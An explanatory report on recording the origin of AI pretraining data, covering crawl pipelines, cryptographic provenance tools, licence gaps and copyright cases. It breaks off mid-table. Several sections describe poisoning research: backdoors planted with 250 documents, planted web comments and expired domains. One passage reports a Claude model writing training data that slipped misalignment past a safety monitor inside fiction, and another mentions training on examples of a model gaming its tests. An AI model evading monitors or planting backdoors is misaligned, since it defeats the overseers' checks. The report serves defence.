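# Tracking the origin of AI pretraining data

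## Training corpora and the software practices that might document them

A pretraining corpus is the text, images or other data that a developer uses for the first and largest stage of training an AI model. For a language model, most of this data usually comes from the public web. To track its origin, a developer keeps a provenance record of where the data came from, who collected it, when, under what terms, and what happened to it afterwards. The part of the record that links each processed item to its inputs is called the lineage.

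Several groups want records of where training data came from. Copyright holders want to know whether a developer used their work. Security researchers worry about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in training data to change how the model behaves. Laws in the European Union and California require developers to publish a summary of their training content. Software companies faced a similar problem with code, and they have working tools for proving where a program came from. Whether those tools suit a training corpus depends a good deal on how developers build it.

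### From web page to token

FineWeb, an open corpus of English web text, is a convenient example because Hugging Face, the company that built it, described every step of making it. The company gives its original size as 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 44 terabytes on disk. That size is no longer unusual. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) puts FineWeb's current size at more than 18.5 trillion tokens, and the technical report *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) gives 20.7 trillion training tokens for a single mid-sized model.

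Building a corpus starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Most open corpora rely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2007; its April 2024 crawl held 2.7 billion pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains that the archive files keep each page's full HTML and metadata about the request. Origin information is most complete at this stage, but it is still thin. The archive includes the page's address and time of capture, but nothing reliable about who wrote the page or whether the site had the right to publish it.

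Text extraction then strips out menus, advertisements and footers, which often contain bylines, dates and licence notices. In *CORTEX*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared their pipeline with four well-known ones (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) and found that none of the four extracts metadata such as the publication date. This looks more like a choice than a technical limit, since *CORTEX* gets its dates from Trafilatura, the open-source library that FineWeb uses to extract text.

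Filtering discards most of what remains. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, describes how rules on web address, length, symbols, repetition and language cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. The surviving documents keep their origin, but the reasons for selecting them are easier to lose. For *CuraWeb* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues dropped five common rules, loosened three more and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code. They kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, where the traditional rules would have kept 12.7 billion. The reasons for selection matter because two developers could both truthfully name Common Crawl as their source and end up with corpora that differ almost threefold in size.

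Deduplication probably destroys the most information about origin. The web is full of mirrors, aggregators and reposts. When Li and colleagues removed only exact copies, 184.9 billion raw documents shrank to 41.4 billion. To catch near-copies, the FineWeb pipeline splits each document into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints match in any group. For documents with similarity *s*, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or 77% at *s* = 0.75 and 92% at *s* = 0.8. If A matches B and B matches C, all three join one cluster, and the pipeline keeps one member at random. The *Olmo 3* pipeline keeps the most recently crawled copy instead.

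Neither rule identifies the original, so a newspaper article can survive only as a copy on a scraper's site, with the scraper's address attached. One dataset on Hugging Face has columns for the number of duplicates and the size of each cluster, but it doesn't record where the copies were. The *Olmo 3* pipeline also cuts repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from the surviving documents. This removes 14% of the text, and many of the documents no longer match any page that ever existed.

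The developer then mixes the sources, deciding how much of each to use. The *Olmo 3* team drew 5.9 trillion tokens from a pool of over 9 trillion and repeated the highest-rated web text up to seven times. Developers also mix in corpora that other people made, and they take those people's account of the data's origin on trust. The scientific papers that *Olmo 3* used for mathematics came from the dataset Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken them from another dataset, RedPajama. Even this unusually open project released a reconstruction of the mix it had sampled during training.

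The last step, tokenising, turns the text into numbers. In a typical arrangement, described by Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) in *OPEN-1B*, the software joins documents end to end, with a separator after each, and slices the result into windows of 4,097 tokens, so one window may hold the end of a recipe and the start of a court judgment. The windows usually omit the documents' web addresses. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, write that preprocessing "systematically" discards source, author and timestamps. This is a fair description of the text models normally train on, but not of all published datasets, since the FineWeb subset in their own experiments comes with URLs. When Fan and colleagues put the URL in front of each passage, a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 60 billion tokens to match the average test score of one trained on 100 billion without URLs,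 at least when the test prompts included worked examples.

### Provenance, attribution and labelling

Discussions of "AI provenance" tend to conflate three matters. For a newspaper article, provenance of training data concerns whether the article entered the corpus, from which address, on what date and under what terms. Attribution concerns whether the article contributed to a particular answer from a model. Labelling concerns whether a model, rather than a journalist, wrote the article.

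Attribution is by far the hardest. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, call it traceability and explain that training turns text into numerical parameters that contain no pointers back to their sources. A perfect record of the corpus would list the candidate sources but would not supply those pointers. Confusingly, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, use the same word for lineage, the ability to list every ancestor and descendant of a dataset or model.

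Labelling marks a model's outputs with watermarks or signed metadata. It matters for provenance because those outputs go back onto the web and into later crawls. Lacking a foolproof detector, the FineWeb paper counted words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", to gauge how much machine-written text recent crawls contained. Reliable labels would have allowed a far better estimate.

### Hashes, signatures, trees and logs

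The software tools all rely on a few cryptographic techniques. One is the hash, a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a standard method, produces 256 bits for any file. Changing a single comma gives a completely different result, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same fingerprint. A matching hash is therefore excellent evidence that a file has not changed, but it can't be used to recognise an article after extraction has removed the menu above it. The fuzzy fingerprints used in deduplication, by contrast, are designed to match when documents are similar.

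To sign a file digitally, the holder of a private key uses it to compute a value from the file's hash, which anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature shows that the private key was used to sign these exact bytes, but not that the contents are true. An attestation is a signed statement that a named step took given inputs and produced given outputs, and its signature likewise doesn't show that the statement is true. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which code it ran, can make attestations harder to fake.

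A Merkle tree extends hashing to large collections. The software hashes every document, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats until one value, the root, remains. Changing any document changes the root. To prove that a document belongs to the collection, its owner supplies only the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root. For the 41.4 billion unique documents in *CuraWeb*, the proof would need 36 hashes, a little over a kilobyte.

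The root can serve as a commitment, a published value that fixes the data without revealing it. A developer could publish a root on the day training starts and prove to a court years later that particular entries were on the list. The commitment would show that the list had not changed since the root was published, but not that the developer trained on that list and nothing else. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that a bare tree does not fully protect privacy, because proofs about one item can leak information about others.

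A transparency log is a public list of signed entries that anyone can inspect and that its operator cannot alter undetected. The idea spread after a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Browser makers now expect certificate issuers to log what they issue. The log lets a website's owner discover a bad certificate, but Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that a certificate's presence in the log does not guarantee that it is good. Bad certificates are discovered this way only if someone checks the log. Website owners have an obvious reason to check, but it is less clear who would monitor a log of training data.

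### SBOMs, build attestations and Content Credentials

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, typically with each one's name, version and supplier. SBOMs are useful because most of the code in a modern program comes from outside developers. Cesarano and Monperrus measured 48 open-source projects of the kind that make up an AI system. The projects directly declare 4,664 dependencies, whose own dependencies bring the total to 11,508 packages, with nearly four lines of inherited code for every line that developers chose. When researchers disclosed a severe flaw in the logging library Log4j in December 2021, many organisations could not tell which of their products contained it. An organisation with an SBOM for each product could look this up. An SBOM for AI, or AIBOM, extends the list to models and datasets.

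Build attestations provide evidence that the program a customer receives really came from the parts listed in its SBOM, which the SBOM alone does not show. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into the company's build process, and the company then signed and shipped the result. With in-toto, each build step produces signed metadata about its inputs and outputs, so that a substitution between steps becomes visible. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how much assurance the evidence gives. Sigstore lets developers sign software without managing keys. A developer logs in through an existing account, receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, signs, and records the signature in a public log. This convenience matters because fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face carried signatures when publishers had to manage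 their own keys, Meiklejohn and colleagues report.

C2PA Content Credentials come from photography and journalism. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, designed the standard for people who cannot tell a genuine photograph from a doctored one. A camera or editing program attaches signed metadata describing how the file was made, and a hash ties the metadata to that exact file. Later edits in compatible software add signed entries that refer back to the earlier ones. The metadata is easily lost, for instance when a website strips it on upload or someone takes a screenshot, so its absence proves nothing. Content Credentials can also mark a picture as AI-generated, which may be one reason people confuse labelling with provenance.

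### Where a corpus stops resembling a program

Meiklejohn and colleagues draw a rough analogy between training a model and building software. Training data corresponds to a program's dependencies, training code to its source code, the training run to the build, and the trained model to the finished program. The analogy is useful, but it fits poorly in several places.

Documents in a training corpus are more numerous than software packages and harder to identify. After deduplication, the *Olmo 3* web pool still held 9.7 billion documents, more than 800,000 times the number of packages in the 48-project stack. Computers can handle billions of rows, but identifying the documents is the greater difficulty. A package's name and version number refer to the same bytes for everyone, while the page at a web address can change overnight with no version number to mark the change. A developer can avoid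 this problem by listing larger units. FineWeb, for example, came from 96 named crawl snapshots, which would be easy to list in a bill of materials, but that list would be close to useless to a novelist who wants to know about one book. The analogy with software therefore works well for snapshots and whole datasets but badly for single documents, where many of the questions about consent and copyright arise.

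Software packages and web pages also differ in who supplies them. A package has maintainers who published it on purpose, chose its licence and can sign it. People who write web pages did not supply them to the corpus, and most don't know that their pages are in it. Usually nobody upstream can vouch for a document or send out a correction. In most cases the earliest possible signature is the crawler's, and by then the text may already have been copied more than once.

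The same source code, compiled in the same environment, can produce identical bits, so an outsider can check a program by rebuilding it and comparing hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that nobody can do this for a trained model. Parallel hardware adds numbers in varying order, which changes how they are rounded, and the differences compound over millions of steps. An attacker who controlled the training cluster could therefore issue valid attestations for a poisoned model. Donaghy and colleagues have since produced an exception by fixing the order of every operation and every batch of data. They released a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose individual training steps anyone can replay, bit for bit, on ordinary hardware. The model is small by current standards, and replaying the whole run on one machine is infeasible, so they divide the checking among many volunteers. Still, it now looks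 as though developers could make training reproducible if they chose to do the extra engineering.

The hardest difference to get around is that correcting a corpus does not correct the models already trained on it. When a software package has a fault, the maintainer issues a fixed version and users install it. Deleting a document from a corpus is just as easy, but a trained model keeps what it learned from that document, and Hohensinner and colleagues find no general method for erasing a person's data from a trained language model. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, which pairs five billion images with captions. Developers had trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on it. The observatory recommended that they withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus note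 that nobody could list those models, because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it. With good lineage records, developers could have made the list, but they would still have had no patch for the models. A record of origin is therefore most useful before training begins, when dropping a document still takes almost no effort.

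## Which harms a record of origin can prevent or trace

A developer's record of a corpus can range from a few lines, one for each crawl snapshot, to a separate entry for every comment on every page. How much detail to keep depends on what the record is for. Besides meeting legal duties to disclose, developers have four main uses for one: keeping out poisoned data, finding illegal content, settling disputes over copies, and tracing a model's bad behaviour to its source. These uses need different information, so a bookseller's receipt that might settle a copyright dispute would not help a developer find a poisoned web page.

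### Pages that change after someone lists them

Many image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the list stays fixed while the images can change. When a domain registration lapses, a new owner can put anything at the old address. In each of the ten datasets they studied, a buyer with $1,000 could have gained control of at least 0.02% of the images, and in one case 0.79%. They knew of no real attack of this kind at the time.

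Carlini and colleagues propose a remedy that is already common in software. The publisher computes a hash of each image when compiling the list, and users discard any download whose hash doesn't match. Two of the ten datasets already came with hashes, but most of the popular download scripts for those datasets never checked them. After the researchers warned the publishers, the publishers of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes, and the researchers added a check to the most widely used download tool.

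Strict checking can discard much of a dataset. For one dataset of 3.3 million images, the researchers had the files as they stood in 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a user who insisted on exact matches would lose two thirds of the dataset. Most of the other online images had presumably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing or re-encoding, but comparing hashes doesn't reveal whether a change was harmless or sabotage. Fuzzy fingerprints would keep more of the images, although an attacker can design an image to match one.

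Hashes also help only if the first copy was good. Carlini and colleagues note that Common Crawl has no trusted first snapshot, so a hash can prove what the crawler received but not that it was safe to use. Wikipedia has a milder version of the problem, because volunteers revert most vandalism quickly but a snapshot taken before they do preserves it. The researchers estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, although they expected bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker well below that. They proposed holding each snapshot back and applying trusted moderators' corrections before release. By their figures, lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. A developer who wants to apply later corrections needs to know which revision of each article the corpus contains, not just the month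 of the snapshot.

### A few hundred documents among billions

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the poisoned share of a corpus hardly matters to whether an attack works. Researchers used to measure poisoning by that share, which made very large corpora look fairly safe. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger, which in this case was producing gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest.

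For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In the pool of 9.7 billion web documents behind *Olmo 3*, they would be about one in 39 million. A summary that breaks a corpus down by percentage could not reveal them. To help, the record must cover individual documents and include details that several poisoned ones might share, such as a domain or a capture date. A developer who finds one poisoned document can then use those details to look for others, though this may fail if the attacker spread them over unrelated sites.

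The experiments leave some doubt about how serious the threat is for deployed models. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though in a related experiment more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Their largest training set, 260 billion tokens, was also about a seventieth the size of FineWeb today.

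### Reputable sites and the strangers who post on them

An attacker needn't own a website, or edit an encyclopedia, to get text into a crawl. Many pages accept comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a finished corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

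A scan of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release detected comments on 3.4%. The researchers then replaced the existing comments with short planted texts, using saved copies so as not to touch live sites, and ran the copies through the tools used for Dolma 3, the corpus behind *Olmo 3*. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, or 5.5% overall. Deduplication made no difference. Multiplying the three probabilities (3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%) gives 0.13%.

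Wikipedia, the usual example of a source open to tampering, supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, about half the 0.13% figure. The comparison needs care because 0.13% is the chance that a planted comment would get through on a page picked at random from the crawl, not an estimate of how much poison the web contains. Graf and colleagues say the figure may be too high, since sites can block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't show. It also comes from a single filtering pipeline.

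They also combine the estimate with the 250-document threshold and conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. This conclusion is less well supported than the estimate, because the poisoned documents in the earlier experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words.

To see whether such comments affect a model, Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with small amounts of planted opinion, for instance that Citroën is better than Renault. They then measured how often each model favoured the planted side. At 1.3 billion parameters, a model trained without planted opinion favoured that side 52.5% of the time. The figure was 63.7% when planted opinion made up 0.001% of tokens, and 71.5% at 0.1%. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, removed most of the effect,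 lowering the three figures to 51.3%, 53.6% and 54.0%. Smaller models kept more of the bias, so the danger to a large, fully trained assistant remains unproven.

The finding still matters for record-keeping. If a stranger posts a false claim under an article on a respected newspaper's site, the record could give the right domain and date and a valid hash, and a developer who trusted the newspaper would still be training on the stranger's text. A better record would mark which passages came from users and whether the site let people post without an account. Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately during extraction, giving less weight to pages with open forms, and comparing captures of the same page over time. The first two rely on page structure that extraction normally discards.

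Lineage also matters when developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the planted false claims. The rewritten text has a new hash, so a claim would be hard to trace without a link to the original page.

### When the text itself looks harmless

Developers also screen the text directly, but this can miss harmful data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data that passed a safety monitor but still made a small research model misaligned. Claude did this mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

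Even a trial run on suspect data alone can miss effects that appear when the data is mixed with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the model answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German, and none of the others. In a more worrying experiment, they trained on examples of a model gaming its tests under a special instruction. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

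Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so the model has no reason to connect the odd behaviour with the name. Clean examples of the same task supply the contrast. They express this in a simple regression model, where the fraction of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively. If a is 50 and c is 1,500, to take illustrative values, then 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 76%. The formula is a hypothesis about the mechanism.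 The language-model experiments all involved fine-tuning small models, and nobody has yet shown the effect in pretraining.

Knowing the supplier can help in such cases, mainly because the developer can then act on more than the text itself. If a contractor wrote the data, the developer can ask how, audit the work or stop buying it. If the developer becomes suspicious later, a supplier label on every example makes it possible to train small models with and without that supplier's data. Work by Clarke and colleagues suggests making this comparison with the full mixture, since the supplier's data might look harmless alone. The benefit is much smaller for crawled text, because the "supplier" is usually just a domain, and its owner may have no connection with the person who wrote the text.

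Clarke and colleagues propose an untested defence in which developers remove templates and tags that identify a source before mixing datasets, because a model could learn to use them as triggers. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, however, adding source information by putting web addresses in front of training passages made training more efficient. A developer can avoid this conflict by keeping source information in a separate record, linked to each passage but absent from the text the model reads.

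### Illegal images

Outsiders could investigate the child abuse images in LAION-5B because LAION, the German nonprofit that built the dataset, had published a link and caption for every image. They couldn't have done the same with a private corpus. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) called the case an extreme example of developers not having or sharing clear records of their training material. That seems only half right, since LAION's record was public and fairly detailed.

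According to Fortune (2023), David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, began looking after a tip from another researcher who had become suspicious because of keywords. Gizmodo reported that his team used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool for identifying prohibited images. They found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. That is about one confirmed image per five million in a dataset of five billion.

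Comparing each file with fingerprints of known abuse images at the time of collection could have kept the images out. A list of trusted domains probably wouldn't have, since the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes them as coming from a wide array of sources. LAION said it had "rigorous filters", but Thiel's impression was that the dataset's builders were enthusiasts without much experience of such safeguards. A useful record would therefore include the result of the check, the tool and the version of the reference list, so that someone could repeat the check when the list grows.

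LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023 and re-released it the following year as Re-LAION-5B. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) described "thousands of links removed", and LAION gave the number as 2,236. Anyone who had built a smaller dataset from the original could remove the same entries if they had kept the links. The equivalent for models would be a list of every model trained on each version, which investigators lacked in 2023. Fingerprint matching finds only images that someone has already identified. Detailed public records also carry a risk, since a list of illegal files can help people find them.

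### The same book, bought or pirated

Copyright disputes can depend on which copy of a work a developer used. In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued the company that makes Claude over its use of books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries, and later bought print books in bulk and scanned them. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were both fair use, an exception in US copyright law for certain unlicensed uses. He also ruled that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use, and that buying a book later did not undo the earlier infringement, though it might reduce the damages.

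The company agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. The settlement left the judge's distinction untested on appeal, and other courts may disagree with it. Still, the distinction shows why a list of titles isn't enough. Two files can contain the same novel but differ in legal status, so the record needs to cover who supplied each copy, when, by what means and under what terms, with a receipt or licence where there is one.

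The record also has to start when files are acquired, before the training corpus is assembled. Anthropic's liability came from acquiring and keeping pirated copies, whether or not it trained on them, and even a perfect list of training documents would omit the copies it didn't train on. If deduplication finds a pirated copy and a purchased copy of the same book and keeps only one file, the record should retain the details of both.

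Better records would have made it easier to work out which books were involved, though they would not have made the pirated copies lawful. Identifying the books was a substantial job because the settlement covered only works with a standard book number (or Amazon's equivalent) and a timely copyright registration. Better records might also have given the authors their evidence sooner, which is a good reason for a developer that pirates books to keep no record at all, whereas one that buys them gains from keeping receipts. Finding data that a developer has left off its list involves testing the model itself.

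### From a bad answer back to a dataset

When a model gives dangerous advice, its developer would like to know which data taught it to. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, tried to build that link, which an ordinary provenance record lacks, into the model. They give each dataset a tag and train on every example in two forms. One is the normal question and answer. In the other, a special marker comes before the question and the dataset's tag comes after the answer. Training minimises the combined error

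L = L_std + β·L_debug

where L_std is the error on the normal form, L_debug is the error on the tagged form, and β sets how much the tagging counts. Afterwards, a developer who puts the marker before a prompt gets an answer followed by the name of a dataset. Ordinary users see no tags.

Mo and colleagues tested this on two models of about eight billion parameters, using four datasets for instruction tuning and a fifth for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers. On questions held out from training, the models named the right dataset about 96% of the time. The method also worked with finer divisions, including separate tags for 199 fictional authors. After further training, the models could refuse questions related to a dataset named in the prompt, so a developer could respond to a newly discovered problem without retraining again. Refusal rates were close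 to 100% for the named dataset and close to zero for the rest.

It is less clear whether the tags reveal where a behaviour came from. The test counted an answer as correct if the model named the dataset the question came from. A model could do this by recognising the topic, even if it had learned the answer elsewhere, such as in pretraining. A separate one-billion-parameter classifier, trained only to sort answers by dataset, did slightly better, at about 98%. Mo and colleagues reply that their method still works when the model may answer only with the letter of a multiple-choice option, where text-matching methods fail. That rules out reliance on the style of the answer, but the model can still recognise the topic from the question. A more convincing test would remove a dataset, retrain the model, and check whether the behaviour disappears.

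The method's main limit is that it needs a reliable source label for every training example before training begins, so it depends on a provenance record and can't replace one. Developers must also build it in from the start, and someone could train a model to give false tags. The experiments did not cover pretraining, and nobody knows whether the method would scale to millions of overlapping sources.

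Other researchers look for the link between harmful answers and training examples after training. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) investigates whether the two can be matched through gradients, which describe how an example would change the model's parameters. This needs no tags, but Mo and colleagues consider such methods computationally demanding for large models and unstable when training has several stages. A developer using them would still need the record of origin to find out where a suspicious example came from.

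| Purpose | Record needed | What the record cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping out poisoned data | Address, capture time and hash for each document; revision number where there is one; labels for user-written passages; supplier of purchased data | Show that the first copy was safe, or connect poisoned documents that share no visible feature |
| Finding illegal content | Link and fingerprint for each file; result and date of each check; list of models trained on each version | Identify illegal images that nobody has catalogued, or remove their effect from a trained model |
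| Settling disputes over copies | Supplier, date, method and terms for every copy acquired, including copies never used in training | Make an unlawful copy lawful, or prove that the developer listed everything |
| Tracing bad behaviour | Dataset label for every training example, kept through each stage of training | Prove that a particular dataset caused a particular answer |

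## Recording where each document came from

A crawler that downloads a web page also receives information that isn't in the page's text, such as the exact address that served the page and the site's rules for automated visitors that day. This information is easy to save during the crawl but often impossible to reconstruct later.

### What to save during the crawl

| Field | Why it is hard to recover later |
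|---|---|
| Address, including any redirects | Text extraction can separate it from the text, which may also appear on dozens of other sites |
| Time of the request | The page may show no date, or only the date of publication |
| Hash of the raw response | Nobody can compute it after the page changes, and a hash of the extracted text matches nothing on the web |
| Crawler's name and operator | Sites set different rules for different crawlers, and sometimes send them different pages |
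| robots.txt and other opt-out signals | Sites overwrite them without keeping the old versions |
| Stated licence, with its wording and location | Licence notices often sit in footers, which extraction removes |
| Place in the crawl archive | Without it, someone has to search billions of records for the original response |

Common Crawl saves most of this. Its archive files use WARC, a standard format for web archives, and record each response's identifier, address, time and hash. The hash uses SHA-1, which researchers broke in 2017 by producing two different files with the same hash, so a developer who expects a dispute should compute a SHA-256 hash as well. Common Crawl also publishes the robots.txt files it fetched. Developers who run private crawlers have no public archive to rely on.

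Robots.txt is a text file in which a site's owner lists the pages each crawler may fetch. The major search engines obey it, although it has no legal force of its own. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits AI training data, traced how these rules changed as AI companies began crawling the web. They studied the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each of three web corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), plus 10,000 random domains that appear in all three. They used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, to track each site's rules month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

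In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora came from sites that completely blocked at least one crawler run by an AI company or a web archive. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The Wayback Machine had missed some domains, which the researchers had to leave out, so a developer can't count on it to fill in a missing record.

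Sites also blocked some crawlers much more than others. In the part of C4 that came from its largest domains, sites that blocked OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the tokens, while sites that blocked Common Crawl supplied 13.3%. At least an eighth of the tokens in this part therefore came from sites that blocked OpenAI's crawler but not Common Crawl's. Anyone can download Common Crawl's archive, including companies whose own crawlers those sites block. A record containing only "robots.txt: allowed" would not show which crawlers the site allowed.

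Some site owners also blocked the wrong crawler names. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of sites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", which Anthropic said were not its crawlers, without blocking ClaudeBot, the crawler it documents. A yes-or-no field would count this as permission, though the owner almost certainly meant to refuse. Saving the whole robots.txt file lets someone later reconsider whether the owner gave permission, and one copy covers every page on the site.

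Terms of service are harder to record because they are written for people. The same researchers estimate that sites whose terms restrict crawling or AI use supplied 43% to 53% of the tokens in the three corpora, though the margins of error are wide (30 percentage points either way for RefinedWeb). Many sites had terms against crawling but no robots.txt file. Most crawlers ignore the terms, so a developer has to deliberately save the page containing them. Sites can also refuse AI training in HTTP response headers or HTML tags, and an image file can carry C2PA's opt-out statement.

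### Missing licences

Most web pages have no licence, which by default leaves all rights with the owner. Ready-made datasets often have no listed licence either. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) checked 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections. These datasets were for fine-tuning, not pretraining, but developers share both kinds through the same websites. For each dataset, annotators gathered the licence information on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself. The three websites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. After annotators traced the datasets back to their creators, the share with no licence found fell to 31%.

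Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*, also found that only 27.6% of all 175,000 public datasets on Hugging Face declared a machine-readable licence in July 2024. Many of the others are probably experiments that nobody else uses, but some popular work also lacks licence tags. When the researchers read the pages of the 100 most-downloaded models without a tag, they found licences for 16, including nine through a link to GitHub.

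Checking linked documents can recover other details too. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) used a language model to score how much developers had disclosed about 26 code-writing models on 20 subjects, including consent and licensing. The average score rose from 1.77 out of 5 using each model's description page alone to 2.82 when the software also followed the page's references. The subjects also include wages and energy use, so these scores are only indirect evidence about datasets. Some references led to documents about a different model or version, which is a good reason to record the exact version that a licence covers.

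A blank licence field can mean that the creators chose not to give a licence or that the website failed to copy it, as Mahari and colleagues point out. A developer can avoid passing on this ambiguity by recording "searched and found none" separately from "did not search", along with the date and the places searched.

### Licences that are wrong

A wrong licence can do more damage than a missing one, because nothing prompts anyone to check it. Mahari and colleagues found that the listed licence implied too permissive a use category for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. The usual cause seems to have been that a contributor mistook the licence on a repository's code for a licence on its data.

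Licences also change when people upload copies. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT licence, a software licence that allows almost any use. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Trust the Label* that the books' rights holders had not granted any such permission. The researchers followed 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it and then to an application on GitHub. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence.

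In the remaining chains, permissive licences reached the application in 95.1% of cases. Share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms, did so in only 4.7%. In the study, 1,656 applications use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Of the model's 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three are share-alike.

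These figures show that a model's licence is poor evidence of the terms on its data, so the record has to go back to each dataset. They do not show that most developers are breaking the law, because Jewitt and colleagues compared labels, and courts have not settled whether a model must inherit the licence of its training data. Only about 7% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, and the rest may be better or worse.

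A record that correctly names a document's licence may still be incomplete. The MIT, Apache and BSD licences let people redistribute a work if they pass on the licence text and copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,015 datasets labelled with one of these licences and found that 96.5% lacked the licence text and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. A developer who records only "MIT", without saving the text and notice, may later be unable to meet the licence's conditions.

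A dataset's creators can also choose a licence in good faith without having the rights to give it. In another audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, traced 3,916 datasets back to their original sources, including 95 of speech and 104 of video. They then compared each dataset's licence with its sources' terms:

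| Share of content | Text (tokens) | Speech (hours) | Video (hours) |
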